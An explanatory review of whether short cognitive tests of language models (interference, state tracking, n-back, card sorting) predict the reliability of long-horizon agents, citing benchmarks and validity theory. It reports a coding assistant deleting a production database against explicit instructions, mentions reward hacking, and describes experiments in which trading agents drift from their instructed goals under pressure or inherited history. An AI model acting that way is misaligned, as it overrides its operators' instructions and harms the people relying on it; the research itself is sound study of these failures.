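# Whether cognitive diagnostics of language models predict long-horizon agent reliability

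## What is being predicted, and from what?

Cognitive diagnostics are short, controlled tests that aim to measure one mental capacity of a language model at a time, such as resisting interference from old information, keeping track of a changing situation or holding on to a goal. Researchers adapted many of them from experimental psychology. The same models now work as agents that carry out tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps with little supervision, and some of their failures look like failures of these capacities.

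*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests whether a wide range of models can give the latest value of several variables after reading a stream of updates. For example, a model might read a patient's blood pressure at triage, ten minutes later and at discharge, and then have to give the last reading. Each round of the test consists of a single prompt and a single answer. Now suppose that the same model runs a stockroom. At step 40 it reads that the warehouse holds 60 cases of a drink. Sales and deliveries change the figure several times, and every change appears in the model's records, but at step 300 it orders the shipment of 60 cases that the warehouse no longer has. In both this error and a failed test, the model uses an old number even though the current one is available. The question is whether the model's test score could have predicted the error in the stockroom.

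The two errors are similar, and *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a case between them. It gave models complete logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release, with explicit rules, and asked for the current state, such as which parcel is now in a given slot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such queries correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of its misses were responses that hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the history. So strong models still show the old failure when the history is complicated enough. But an agent can recount the shelves, keep notes and notice that a shipment was returned, which a model reading a log cannot do, so the similarity alone doesn't show that one error predicts the other.

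### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a program that, after training on a very large body of text, produces new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Any information it needs for a task must be in that window unless the model learned it in training.

Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can change test scores considerably. Guo and colleagues found that brief reasoning improved the accuracy of Qwen, an open model, on prompts with many overwritten values, but allowing longer answers without reasoning did not. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even with reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right, so their scores on that version of the test can't predict any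 difference in their reliability.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, the result goes into the context window, and the model chooses again. This software is called the scaffold (some researchers say harness). It also supplies tools, notes, memory and checks, and it controls what stays in the window when space runs out. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every action and result in order.

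*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how long a trajectory can get. One agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. It has 18 tools for ordering, pricing, restocking and looking things up, including a notebook that persists when the scaffold compresses the conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol, which earned the most, averaged 3,950 tool calls per run.

A diagnostic normally tests a model by itself, but the later behaviour comes from the model and its scaffold together. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as that pair. It tests eight models on monitoring tasks that last for simulated weeks, and varies how the agent schedules its next activity. On two browser tasks, agents that set their own sleep timer sometimes skipped entire days and did far worse than agents that managed a list of scheduled jobs, even though the models were the same. A forecast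 therefore needs to specify the scaffold as well as the model.

### Three outcomes to forecast

Language model agents can fail on long tasks in at least three ways, and a test that predicts one kind of failure may not predict the others.

The first is drift from instructions, in which an agent departs over time from the goal it was given. The harm can be serious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Such an incident alone does not establish drift, because someone has to read the trajectory to see whether the agent had followed the rule for a while before breaking it. Jin and colleagues list forgetting the instruction, along with sleeping too long and spending the budget early, among the habits that can ruin a whole run.

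Lost task state differs from drift in that the agent still pursues the right goal, but its account of the situation is no longer accurate. In one *AutoVend* run, the model Kimi K3 had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but when it tried to restock seven sites on day 170, the simulator rejected all 49 allocations because those particular products were not in stock. In another run, the same model ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it. Giving the agent the right information does not always help. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that the agent acted on the latest value in 30 of the 55 test episodes in which the text retrieved from memory contained it.

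Errors compound when one mistake makes the next more likely. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson with a single vending machine, includes an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed its orders had arrived before they had, and told a helper program to stock goods that were not there. When this failed, it looked for a support team that did not exist, and it eventually announced that the business was closing, all within about 18 simulated days. The run began with lost state and ended in compounding errors, so a grader who sees only the final balance cannot tell the two apart. Errors can also recur without getting worse. On day 163 of an *AutoVend* run, GLM-5.3-Flash requested four units of a product at each of four sites when only three units remained in total, and corrected itself after the rejection. Five days later it made the same four requests and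 the same correction.

Tests of interference and state tracking are clearly relevant to lost state, and tests of goal maintenance are clearly relevant to drift. It is less clear which short test would be relevant to compounding, because compounding depends on what an agent does after a mistake, and a test that stops at the first answer can't measure this.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

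Agent benchmarks usually report pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test built on simulated customer service, proposed a stricter figure, pass^k, the chance that all of k repeated runs succeed. (An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It rises with k, while pass^k falls.) If every run has the same chance p of success and the runs are independent, then

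pass^k = p^k

and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a chance of 0.9^8, or 43%, of eight successes in a row. At 99% per run the figure is 92%. At 75% it is 10%.

Agents succeed on every run of a task more often than this formula predicts from their average success rate, because failures cluster by task. In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks on a single run and on about 25% of them in all of eight runs, where the formula gives 2%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR tracks what agents can do, describes the pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50% and its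 pass^8 would be 33%, nearly all of which would come from the tasks it never fails. Researchers therefore compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. If c of n recorded runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

The gap between the two measures remains wide in newer models. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Kimi K3 had the highest average per run, at 73.8%, but even the strongest models succeeded in all three runs on fewer than 60% of the tasks.

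*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes capability, whether a model succeeds on a single attempt, from reliability, whether it succeeds consistently over repeated attempts and as tasks get longer. Agent reliability here means consistent success, not just consistent outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, so an agent that always fails gets the same perfect 1 as an agent that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. *AutoVend* also found similar consistency at different levels of success. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with about three times the assets of Claude Sonnet 5.5, yet the results of both varied by around 11% of their mean from run to run, compared with 46% for Kimi K3. These percentages are rough because each model had only three runs.

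Psychologists use the word reliability for something else again, how far a test gives the same subject the same score when repeated. Score consistency is a safer name for it. It matters because noise on either side hides a real relation. In the classical theory of tests,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the test × consistency of the outcome).

If a diagnostic has a consistency of 0.9 and the agent outcome has a consistency of 0.4, a perfect underlying correlation between them would be measured as 0.6. This is a practical problem because agent scores vary between runs. When Jin and colleagues divided up the variation in scores among the five strongest models on each task, the largest part on every task came from differences between repeated runs of the same model in the same scaffold.

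### What it takes to validate a test

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. At 1 they rise together exactly, at 0 there is no linear relation, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. Its square gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters unexplained. Rank correlation keeps only the order. If n models have no ties and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, Spearman's version is

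ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two are swapped, their Spearman rank correlation is 0.9. Someone choosing a model often needs to know only the order.

Such figures are unreliable when samples are small. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a contest for industrial agents that ranked teams on a public leaderboard and on a hidden evaluation. The two rankings correlated at 0.69 for the 20 teams on the planning track and at −0.13 for the 13 on the execution track. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with a fair amount of agreement or of reversal. Samples this small are not unusual in this field. *AutoVend* compares five models and *ReLiveGym* eight, and Rabanser and colleagues had 15.

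*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a basic procedure for validating a test, in which researchers give the test, obtain an independent measure of the behaviour of interest from the same subjects, and correlate the two. The paper calls the second measure the criterion, or in plainer terms the outcome measure. If researchers take it some time after the test, the correlation expresses predictive validity. In the paper's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may find that the score on a block test predicts something he does care about. The delay matters less for a language model with fixed weights than for people, because the model does not change between the test and the job, and it is more important that the outcome comes from separate tasks.

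Cronbach and Meehl distinguish using a test to predict an outcome from claiming that it measures a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate to explain the scores. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

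Cronbach and Meehl argue that constructs matter even to practical users, who keep having to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has yet computed a correlation. Even an operator who only wants a warning of failure has this problem with each new model and each new scaffold. If an interference score forecasts failures because it reflects how well a model picks the current value from among old ones, there is some reason to expect the forecast to carry over to new models and scaffolds. But if it works only because larger models do better at everything, it won't help the operator choose between two large models.

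The outcome measure may also be no sounder than the test. METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task as intended. A benchmark is also only a stand-in for real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the group's standard for its own employees.

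Incremental validity is how much a test improves a forecast that already includes measures that are more general or easier to obtain. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it adds nothing to a forecast that already includes age. The same can happen with a diagnostic. Its scores might correlate at 0.6 with agent reliability, while a general capability index correlates at 0.8 with reliability and at 0.75 with the diagnostic. The index alone then implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 between the diagnostic and reliability. This equals the observed correlation, so a linear forecast that already contains the index gives the diagnostic a weight of zero.

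### The price of finding out the slow way

One could measure reliability directly by running the agents, but that is expensive. The figures in *AutoVend* imply about $240 in model fees for each run of GPT-6.1 Sol. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software repair tasks, at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models, so the eight passes needed for pass^8 would cost over $17,000. Cost also limits the available evidence. Jin and colleagues left out stronger models when a cheaper one from the same family had already used up $20 in one run.

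It is also slow. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours of human working time were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

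Waiting for an agent to flag its own trouble is a poor substitute for predicting it. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), an interference study of 39 models, found that more than 97% of wrong retrievals carried no sign of uncertainty, so an outdated stock figure is likely to look the same as a current one.

A short test would not have to be very accurate to be worth running. An operator with ten candidate models could drop the three with the worst scores, spend the savings on longer trials of the rest, and lose little if the test had misjudged one of the three. The test would need to be more accurate if the operator used it to decide whether a model can delete records without a human check, because one wrong forecast there can cost more than all the trials together.

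## What do the interference, state-tracking and goal-maintenance tests measure?

In a memory experiment, a person has to remember the material because the experimenter takes it away. A language model usually still has all of it in the context window when it answers. Researchers kept the human names for most of the tests they adapted for models, but the tests may no longer measure the same thing because the model has little to remember.

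In digit span, one of the oldest memory tests, the subject repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) ran text versions of 13 psychological tests, including this one, on 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. The models repeated nine digits forwards correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people. Because the list stays visible to the model, repeating it only requires copying, while reversing it still requires reordering the digits.

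### Interference from old values

Wang and Sun built their test, PI-LLM, around proactive interference, in which older information makes it harder to recall the newer information that replaced it. In their sample item, the model tracks three categories, or keys: visual art, tools and landform. It reads a stream of updates in mixed order, such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: hook remover" and "visual art: Pollock", until each key has had four values. At the end of the prompt, the model has to give the current value of each key. The correct answers are seascape, hammer and dune. The full test has up to 46 keys with 3 to 400 updates each. The score is the share of keys for which the model returns the last value.

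Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, u:

accuracy ≈ a − b log u

where a and b differ between models. Each doubling therefore costs about the same number of percentage points, whether it is from 10 updates to 20 or from 100 to 200. Most models fell to nearly zero or were on course to do so.

The wrong answers were mainly overwritten values. With few updates, they tended to be values from just before the last one, and with more updates they came from much earlier in the stream. Under the heaviest loads, models also returned values that had never appeared, or no value at all. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* classified 9,753 errors from a very similar test: 56% were old values of the right key, 43% were missing answers and 0.2% were invented values. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model confused old and new values, since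 an answer can be missing for other reasons.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control with prompts of fixed length. Every prompt had 46 keys with the same number of updates, and only the number of keys in the final query changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, and right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Prompt length can't explain that drop, although a query about 46 keys also needs a longer answer. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about a single variable, in prompts of equal length with and without overwriting. GPT-4o and open models with around 70 billion parameters answered every 320-line prompt correctly when nothing in it overwrote the target, but made errors when the target had 64 old values.

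The Interference Endurance Score reduces a model's whole curve to one number, the area under it when the number of updates is on a logarithmic scale. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* applies the same idea to keys with between 3 and 300 values:

score = ∫ A(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300

where A(N) is the percentage of correct answers when each key has had N values. A model that never errs gets 100 × log₁₀(301/4), or about 188.

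Larger models tend to score higher, but it is not clear by how much. Wang and Sun regressed the score on size class and context length for 30 open models. Together these explained 26% of the variation, and only size was a significant predictor. They left out reasoning models, most of which took too long to finish the tests. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, which also covers closed models, size explained 6% of the variation, which was not significant. But the sizes of closed models are estimates. The paper lists GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, although they scored 99, 109 and 21, so its regression is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

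The same paper shows that forecasters can't rely on a single session when keys have 200 or more values. Each session used a fresh random stream, and at that load accuracy tended to jump between above 85% and below 5% from one session to the next. The study therefore ran at least five sessions per condition and stopped when the average was stable or after 50 sessions.

Wang and Sun interpret the results as a limit on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and use it, because people with more of that capacity resist interference better. Three findings suggest that the human concept may not apply to models. The models' accuracy kept falling as old values accumulated, whereas people's accuracy levels off. All 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* were also worse at returning the last value than the first one from the same stream, whereas people in comparable experiments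 usually lose the older association more easily. Finally, the models' scores for returning the first and last values correlated at only 0.21, which is hard to reconcile with a single memory capacity determining both.

Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the current value from the internal states of two open models. On dialogues where Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85%, compared with at most 6.4% when they shuffled the labels. The result for Llama-3.1-8B was similar. The models still held the current value but failed to select it. This fits what Wang and Sun found when they tried to reduce such errors. Telling models to forget the earlier updates barely helped, but inserting a fake exchange, in which a user had already asked about the earlier updates and received an answer, helped a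 great deal. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45.

PI-LLM measures how well a model selects the current value from many similar ones. This ability is narrower than working memory, but it is close to what the stockroom agent needed when it ordered stock based on an old figure.

### Keeping track of what is where

In an interference test, the correct answer appears in the text as the latest value, but a state-tracking test can require the model to work out an answer that the text never states. The usual form is entity tracking, in which the model reads a description of some boxes and a list of changes to their contents, then answers what one of them holds at the end. For example, a book starts in box 1 and a key in box 2. Someone moves the book to box 3, then swaps the contents of boxes 2 and 3. Box 2 now holds the book, although no sentence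 states this. Scoring is simple because a program can carry out the same moves and check the answer.

Guo and colleagues test a much harder version, using warehouse and software-release logs. Sixteen slots each hold one item, and each operation rotates the items among two, three or four slots. Only committed operations on the production branch count, so the model must also ignore cancelled and trial operations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 got fewer than half of the queries right.

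Scores here depend on the model's method as well as its ability to track state. In all 31 answers that Opus 4.8 completed, it traced the queried slot backwards through the log. In six of the nine that ran out of space, it had instead started to simulate all sixteen slots from the beginning. Scores also depend on the length of the chain. On four pilot logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer wrong when given the full history, but got them all right when the log included an accurate summary of the slots as they stood before the last 512 operations.

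Models do much better with shorter histories. Guo and colleagues also gave four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, up to 96 changes to the requirements of a booking or a schedule and asked for the best decision. The models chose it on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Every other response was a refusal, a cut-off answer or an answer in an invalid format.

A model in these tests reads a finished log, whereas an agent also changes the state by its own actions. The Spatial Working Memory test comes closer to that. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) includes it in NeuroCognition, a set of three adapted clinical tests given to ten models. The model opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. When it finds the token, another appears in a box that has not held one before. If box 3 was empty and box 5 held the token,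 the model should now consider box 3 again but not box 5. The easy version has 8 boxes and one type of token. The hard version has 12 boxes and two types, for a total of 24 tokens, and allows up to 144 guesses.

The score multiplies progress by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors:

S = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

The model makes an error when it opens a box that can no longer hold a token, reopens a box it found empty even though nothing has changed since, or names a box that doesn't exist. On the hard text version, o4-mini found all 24 tokens in about 79 guesses, of which 15 were errors, so its score was 1 − 15/79, or 0.81.

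Eleven people took the same test under two conditions. They averaged 0.90 when they could neither see their earlier moves nor take notes, and 0.98 when they could see the full history. They said their errors without the history came mainly from forgetting which boxes they had opened. Models always had the history, so 0.98 is the fair comparison. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the adapted test does not measure the maintenance part of working memory but still measures manipulation, which is selecting and updating information in order to act on it.

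Whether the box test isolates tracking depends on the format. When the boxes appeared only in an image, many models repeatedly chose coordinates where there was no box. Grok 4.1 Fast did so on about 51 of its 64 guesses on the easy version. These errors show a failure to read the image and provide little evidence about tracking. GPT-5's score on the hard version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the image, although the text added no new information about the state.

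The scores also vary between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three runs, and GLM-4.6V averaged 0.57 on the hard text version, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Some of this variation is luck, because each run places the tokens in new positions. Differences between models still accounted for 88% of the variation in the image scores. But those scores range from 0 to 1, and an operator choosing between two models with similar scores would need many more than three runs.

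If models struggle to reconstruct the state from a long history, accurate notes should help. Haznitrama and colleagues added automatic notes to each turn, listing which boxes had held each token and which the model had opened since. On the hard text version, the average score of eight models rose from 0.81 to 0.89, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The two weakest models gained the most, with GLM-4.5V rising from 0.54 to 0.85 and GLM-4.6V from 0.57 to 0.80, while four models that already scored above 0.86 lost between 0.01 and 0.04. With only three runs each, the small losses could be noise. In one transcript, the model at first misread the note "Opened boxes: 12" as a count, when it meant that the model had opened box number 12. Haznitrama and colleagues tested hints only on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with patterns, where telling ten models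 what kinds of rule to look for had no significant effect.

### Holding a rule and letting it go

The third NeuroCognition test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which clinicians use to see whether a patient can adapt when a rule changes. The model has to match a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without being told which. Suppose the card shows two red triangles and the model picks the option with two green triangles. If it learns that this is incorrect, the rule can't be number or shape, so it must be colour. The model completes a rule by making five correct matches in a row, and the rule then changes without notice. If the model needs g guesses to complete a rule, it earns 5/g for that rule, and it earns zero for any rule it doesn't complete. The score is the average over all the rules.

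Perseveration is sticking to a rule that feedback has already eliminated. Failure to maintain set is losing a rule after finding it, which the benchmark counts as errors made after three correct matches in a row and before the rule changes. On the hard text version, GLM-4.5V never lost a rule it had found, but it chose by an eliminated rule on 68% of the turns where feedback had eliminated at least one. Qwen3-VL-235B had a perseveration rate of 51% and made errors on 48% of the turns after it had found a rule.

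The change of format weakens this test less than the others. The rule never appears in the history, so a model must still infer it from the feedback even when it can see all its earlier moves. The human data are consistent with this, since seeing the history raised people's scores by 0.06 on card sorting and by 0.08 on the search for tokens. Notes also seemed to help models more consistently on this test, though even the clearest gain, on the hard image version, was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

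Failure to maintain set seems to resemble an agent departing from its instructions after a good start, but on a much smaller scale. A rule counts as found after three correct matches and changes after five, so a model that makes no mistakes has to hold it for only two turns after finding it. Eight of the ten models had no such failures on the hard text version, which shows that they can hold a rule for a few turns but not whether they could do so for hundreds.

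### N-back and the wrong task

In the n-back test, the subject sees a series of letters and says for each one whether it matches the letter n positions earlier. If the letters are G, V and g, the third is a match in the 2-back version, where capitals don't matter. Psychologists use the test to measure working memory, since a person has to keep the last n letters in mind and update them constantly. The usual score, d′, combines the rate of correct matches (hits) with the rate of false alarms:

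d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A subject who answers "match" to everything gets no credit for it.

An earlier study by Gong and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 had a working-memory capacity of about three items, similar to people's, because it did poorly on 2-back and 3-back. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) suggests instead that models were doing a different task from the one they were given. Weak models' errors were consistent with doing 1-back when instructed to do 2-back. Intermediate models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start with the correct task and switch to a different one as their errors accumulated. If so, a low average score mostly reflects a change of task partway through rather than a limit on working memory.

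The n-back result is one of the more suggestive for predicting agent reliability, because it combines goal drift with compounding errors in a short test. An n-back session continues after a mistake, and the model's earlier answers can stay in its context and influence the next one.

Hou and colleagues ran n-back with the earlier letters and answers visible, so there was nothing to remember. The models still answered "match" to 33% of ordinary non-matching letters in the 2-back version, compared with 7% for people. The excess remained among the 32 models with significantly more hits than false alarms. Only three models, all of which reason before answering, reached 80% balanced accuracy, which weights matches and non-matches equally. The models also had trouble with lures, which are letters that match an earlier one at the wrong distance. Their hit rate was only 5 percentage points above their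 false-alarm rate on lures, compared with 37 points for people.

The same study tested whether the categories of human psychology hold for models. Scores on digit span and n-back, which both test working memory, correlated at 0.32 among people but at 0.08 among models. Noise can't explain the difference, since the models' scores had a consistency of at least 0.97. Hou and colleagues then tried to predict a model's score on each of the 13 tests, using model families left out of the fitting. They started with a general dimension of performance, then added the model's scores on other tests from the same human category, such as working memory or cognitive control. This reduced the error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%, and about 15% of all possible random groupings of the tests did at least as well. In simulations with groups as distinct as those in the human data, random groupings rarely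 did so well, so the method could probably have found such groups in the models if they existed.

Individual tests such as n-back may still predict something about agents, but calling an n-back score a measure of working memory gives no extra reason to expect that it will.

### How close do the tests come to goal maintenance?

Goal maintenance means continuing to follow the original instruction despite distraction, pressure or delay. Two of the tests in *CogBattery* cover distraction. One is the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word, which is hard when the word "red" is printed in blue. In the text version, the model gets a colour word with a separate colour label and has to give the label. The models' accuracy fell from 93% when the word and label agreed to 56% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. On conflicting items, the models answered with the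 word 38% of the time, although the instruction told them not to.

Most of this seems to be a weakness of small models. Across all 54 models, conflict raised the error rate by 32 percentage points more than it did in people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was 4 points, and its interval included zero. In the go/no-go test, where the model must respond to one colour and hold back otherwise, none of these nine ever responded when it should have held back. People did so 21% of the time, but they were under time pressure, which the text version lacks.

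Neither test involves much delay. In both, the instruction conflicts with the item in front of the model, and each item is only a few words long. A direct test of goal maintenance for agents would state a goal once, give the model many turns of other work and some pressure to abandon it, and then check whether the model still follows the goal when it matters. Stroop scores could predict goal drift only if resisting a distracting word draws on the same ability as following an instruction from 300 steps earlier, and the weak correlations between tests in *CogBattery* give little reason to assume that it does.

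### Scores of the strongest models

GPT-5's scores on several of these tests give a rough idea of how much room each test leaves to distinguish between strong models. The first row comes from Guo and colleagues, the second from *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, and the rest from Haznitrama and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-5 | Another strong model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable with 256 old values | 36 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 34 | 36 |
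| 46 keys with 3 to 300 values each (endurance score) | 99 | Claude 4.5 Opus: 170 | 188 |
| Spatial Working Memory, hard, text | 1.00 | Gemini 3 Pro: 1.00 | 1 |
| Spatial Working Memory, hard, image | 0.63 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.79 | 1 |
| Card sorting, hard, text | 0.82 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.78 | below 1 |

Models score at ceiling on the text version of the token search and close to it on card sorting. GPT-5 showed neither perseveration nor failure to maintain set on the hard text version of card sorting, so the points it lost there were for guesses that were almost unavoidable because the rule was hidden. Both results are for models from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. The image version of the token search leaves more room for improvement, but its scores depend on vision as well as tracking.

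The best models can now handle interference from a single variable, but GPT-5 still struggled with interference across 46 keys. The number of keys may not be the only reason, because Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5 with medium reasoning, whereas *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* counts it among the standard models that do not reason by default. Extra reasoning did not guarantee success in that paper, though, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored only 22.

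The long operation logs leave the most room for improvement among models released in 2026, but they take many tokens to answer. Half of the answers that Claude Opus 4.8 completed were longer than about 44,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 reached its 128,000-token limit on all four pilot logs without giving an answer, so its score of zero doesn't show whether it would have tracked the slots correctly with a higher limit.

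## How do agents drift from their goals and lose track of state?

To measure goal drift, researchers need a task in which each action shows which goal the agent is following. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a fictional investment fund's portfolio. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, gives the agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owns. Each step is one quarter. The agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it has tools for looking up emissions, buying and selling. Stocks of high-emission companies grow much faster than those of low-emission companies, so the agent can't pursue both profit and low emissions.

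One experiment pressures an agent for 30 quarters, though no message tells it to change its goal. News articles describe rival funds that dropped their environmental rules and did better, clients complain by email about poor returns, and colleagues ask distracting technical questions. If the agent gives in, later articles praise its new direction.

In another experiment, the prompt instructs the agent to maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The simulation fixes the quarter in which the fund reaches that figure, but the agent has to check whether it has happened. The profit phase lasts up to 64 quarters, and only the ten quarters after it count towards the score.

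Drift through action compares the test run with a baseline run that has the same goal and no pressure:

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal. If φ is 80% in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio, relative to the baseline, that remains in stocks the agent should have sold. Negative differences count as zero in both scores, so they run from 0 to 1.

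All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. Drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. With the profit goal, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. But adding a few sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague prompt, since an agent that receives repeated complaints from the fund's clients and staff might conclude that the fund wants something else.

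That explanation works less well for goal switching, where the prompt was always explicit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. When asked about its goal at the end of runs that combined switching with pressure, it usually described something close to profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even when the profit phase alone took over 90,000 tokens and the whole context exceeded 100,000. It drifted slightly through inaction in the hardest condition. Inaction was the larger problem for the other models too. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent its new money correctly after the switch, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old stocks it kept.

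Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause. They first replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the distance from the original instruction explains little. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of behaviour in their context. The models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to drift most here, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they call this evidence only suggestive. The drift score is also flawed here, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools and so gets the maximum score without having pursued any other goal.

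Finally, the strongest and weakest models each continued runs that the other had started. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed drift through action for the first time when it continued a run by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) built their main experiment on this last idea. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. Under the original pressure, with an explicit instruction to maximise profit, none drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each model the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters.

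Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. All the models started from the same earlier run, so a different one might have produced a different ranking.

In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini's goal switched after 32 quarters, before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their prompt told the agents to use the whole budget. In the pressure experiment, GPT-5-mini recovered only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held, so it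 failed under the less explicit wording at least partly because it misunderstood the budget.

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. Then the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude usually switched when it could reason first.

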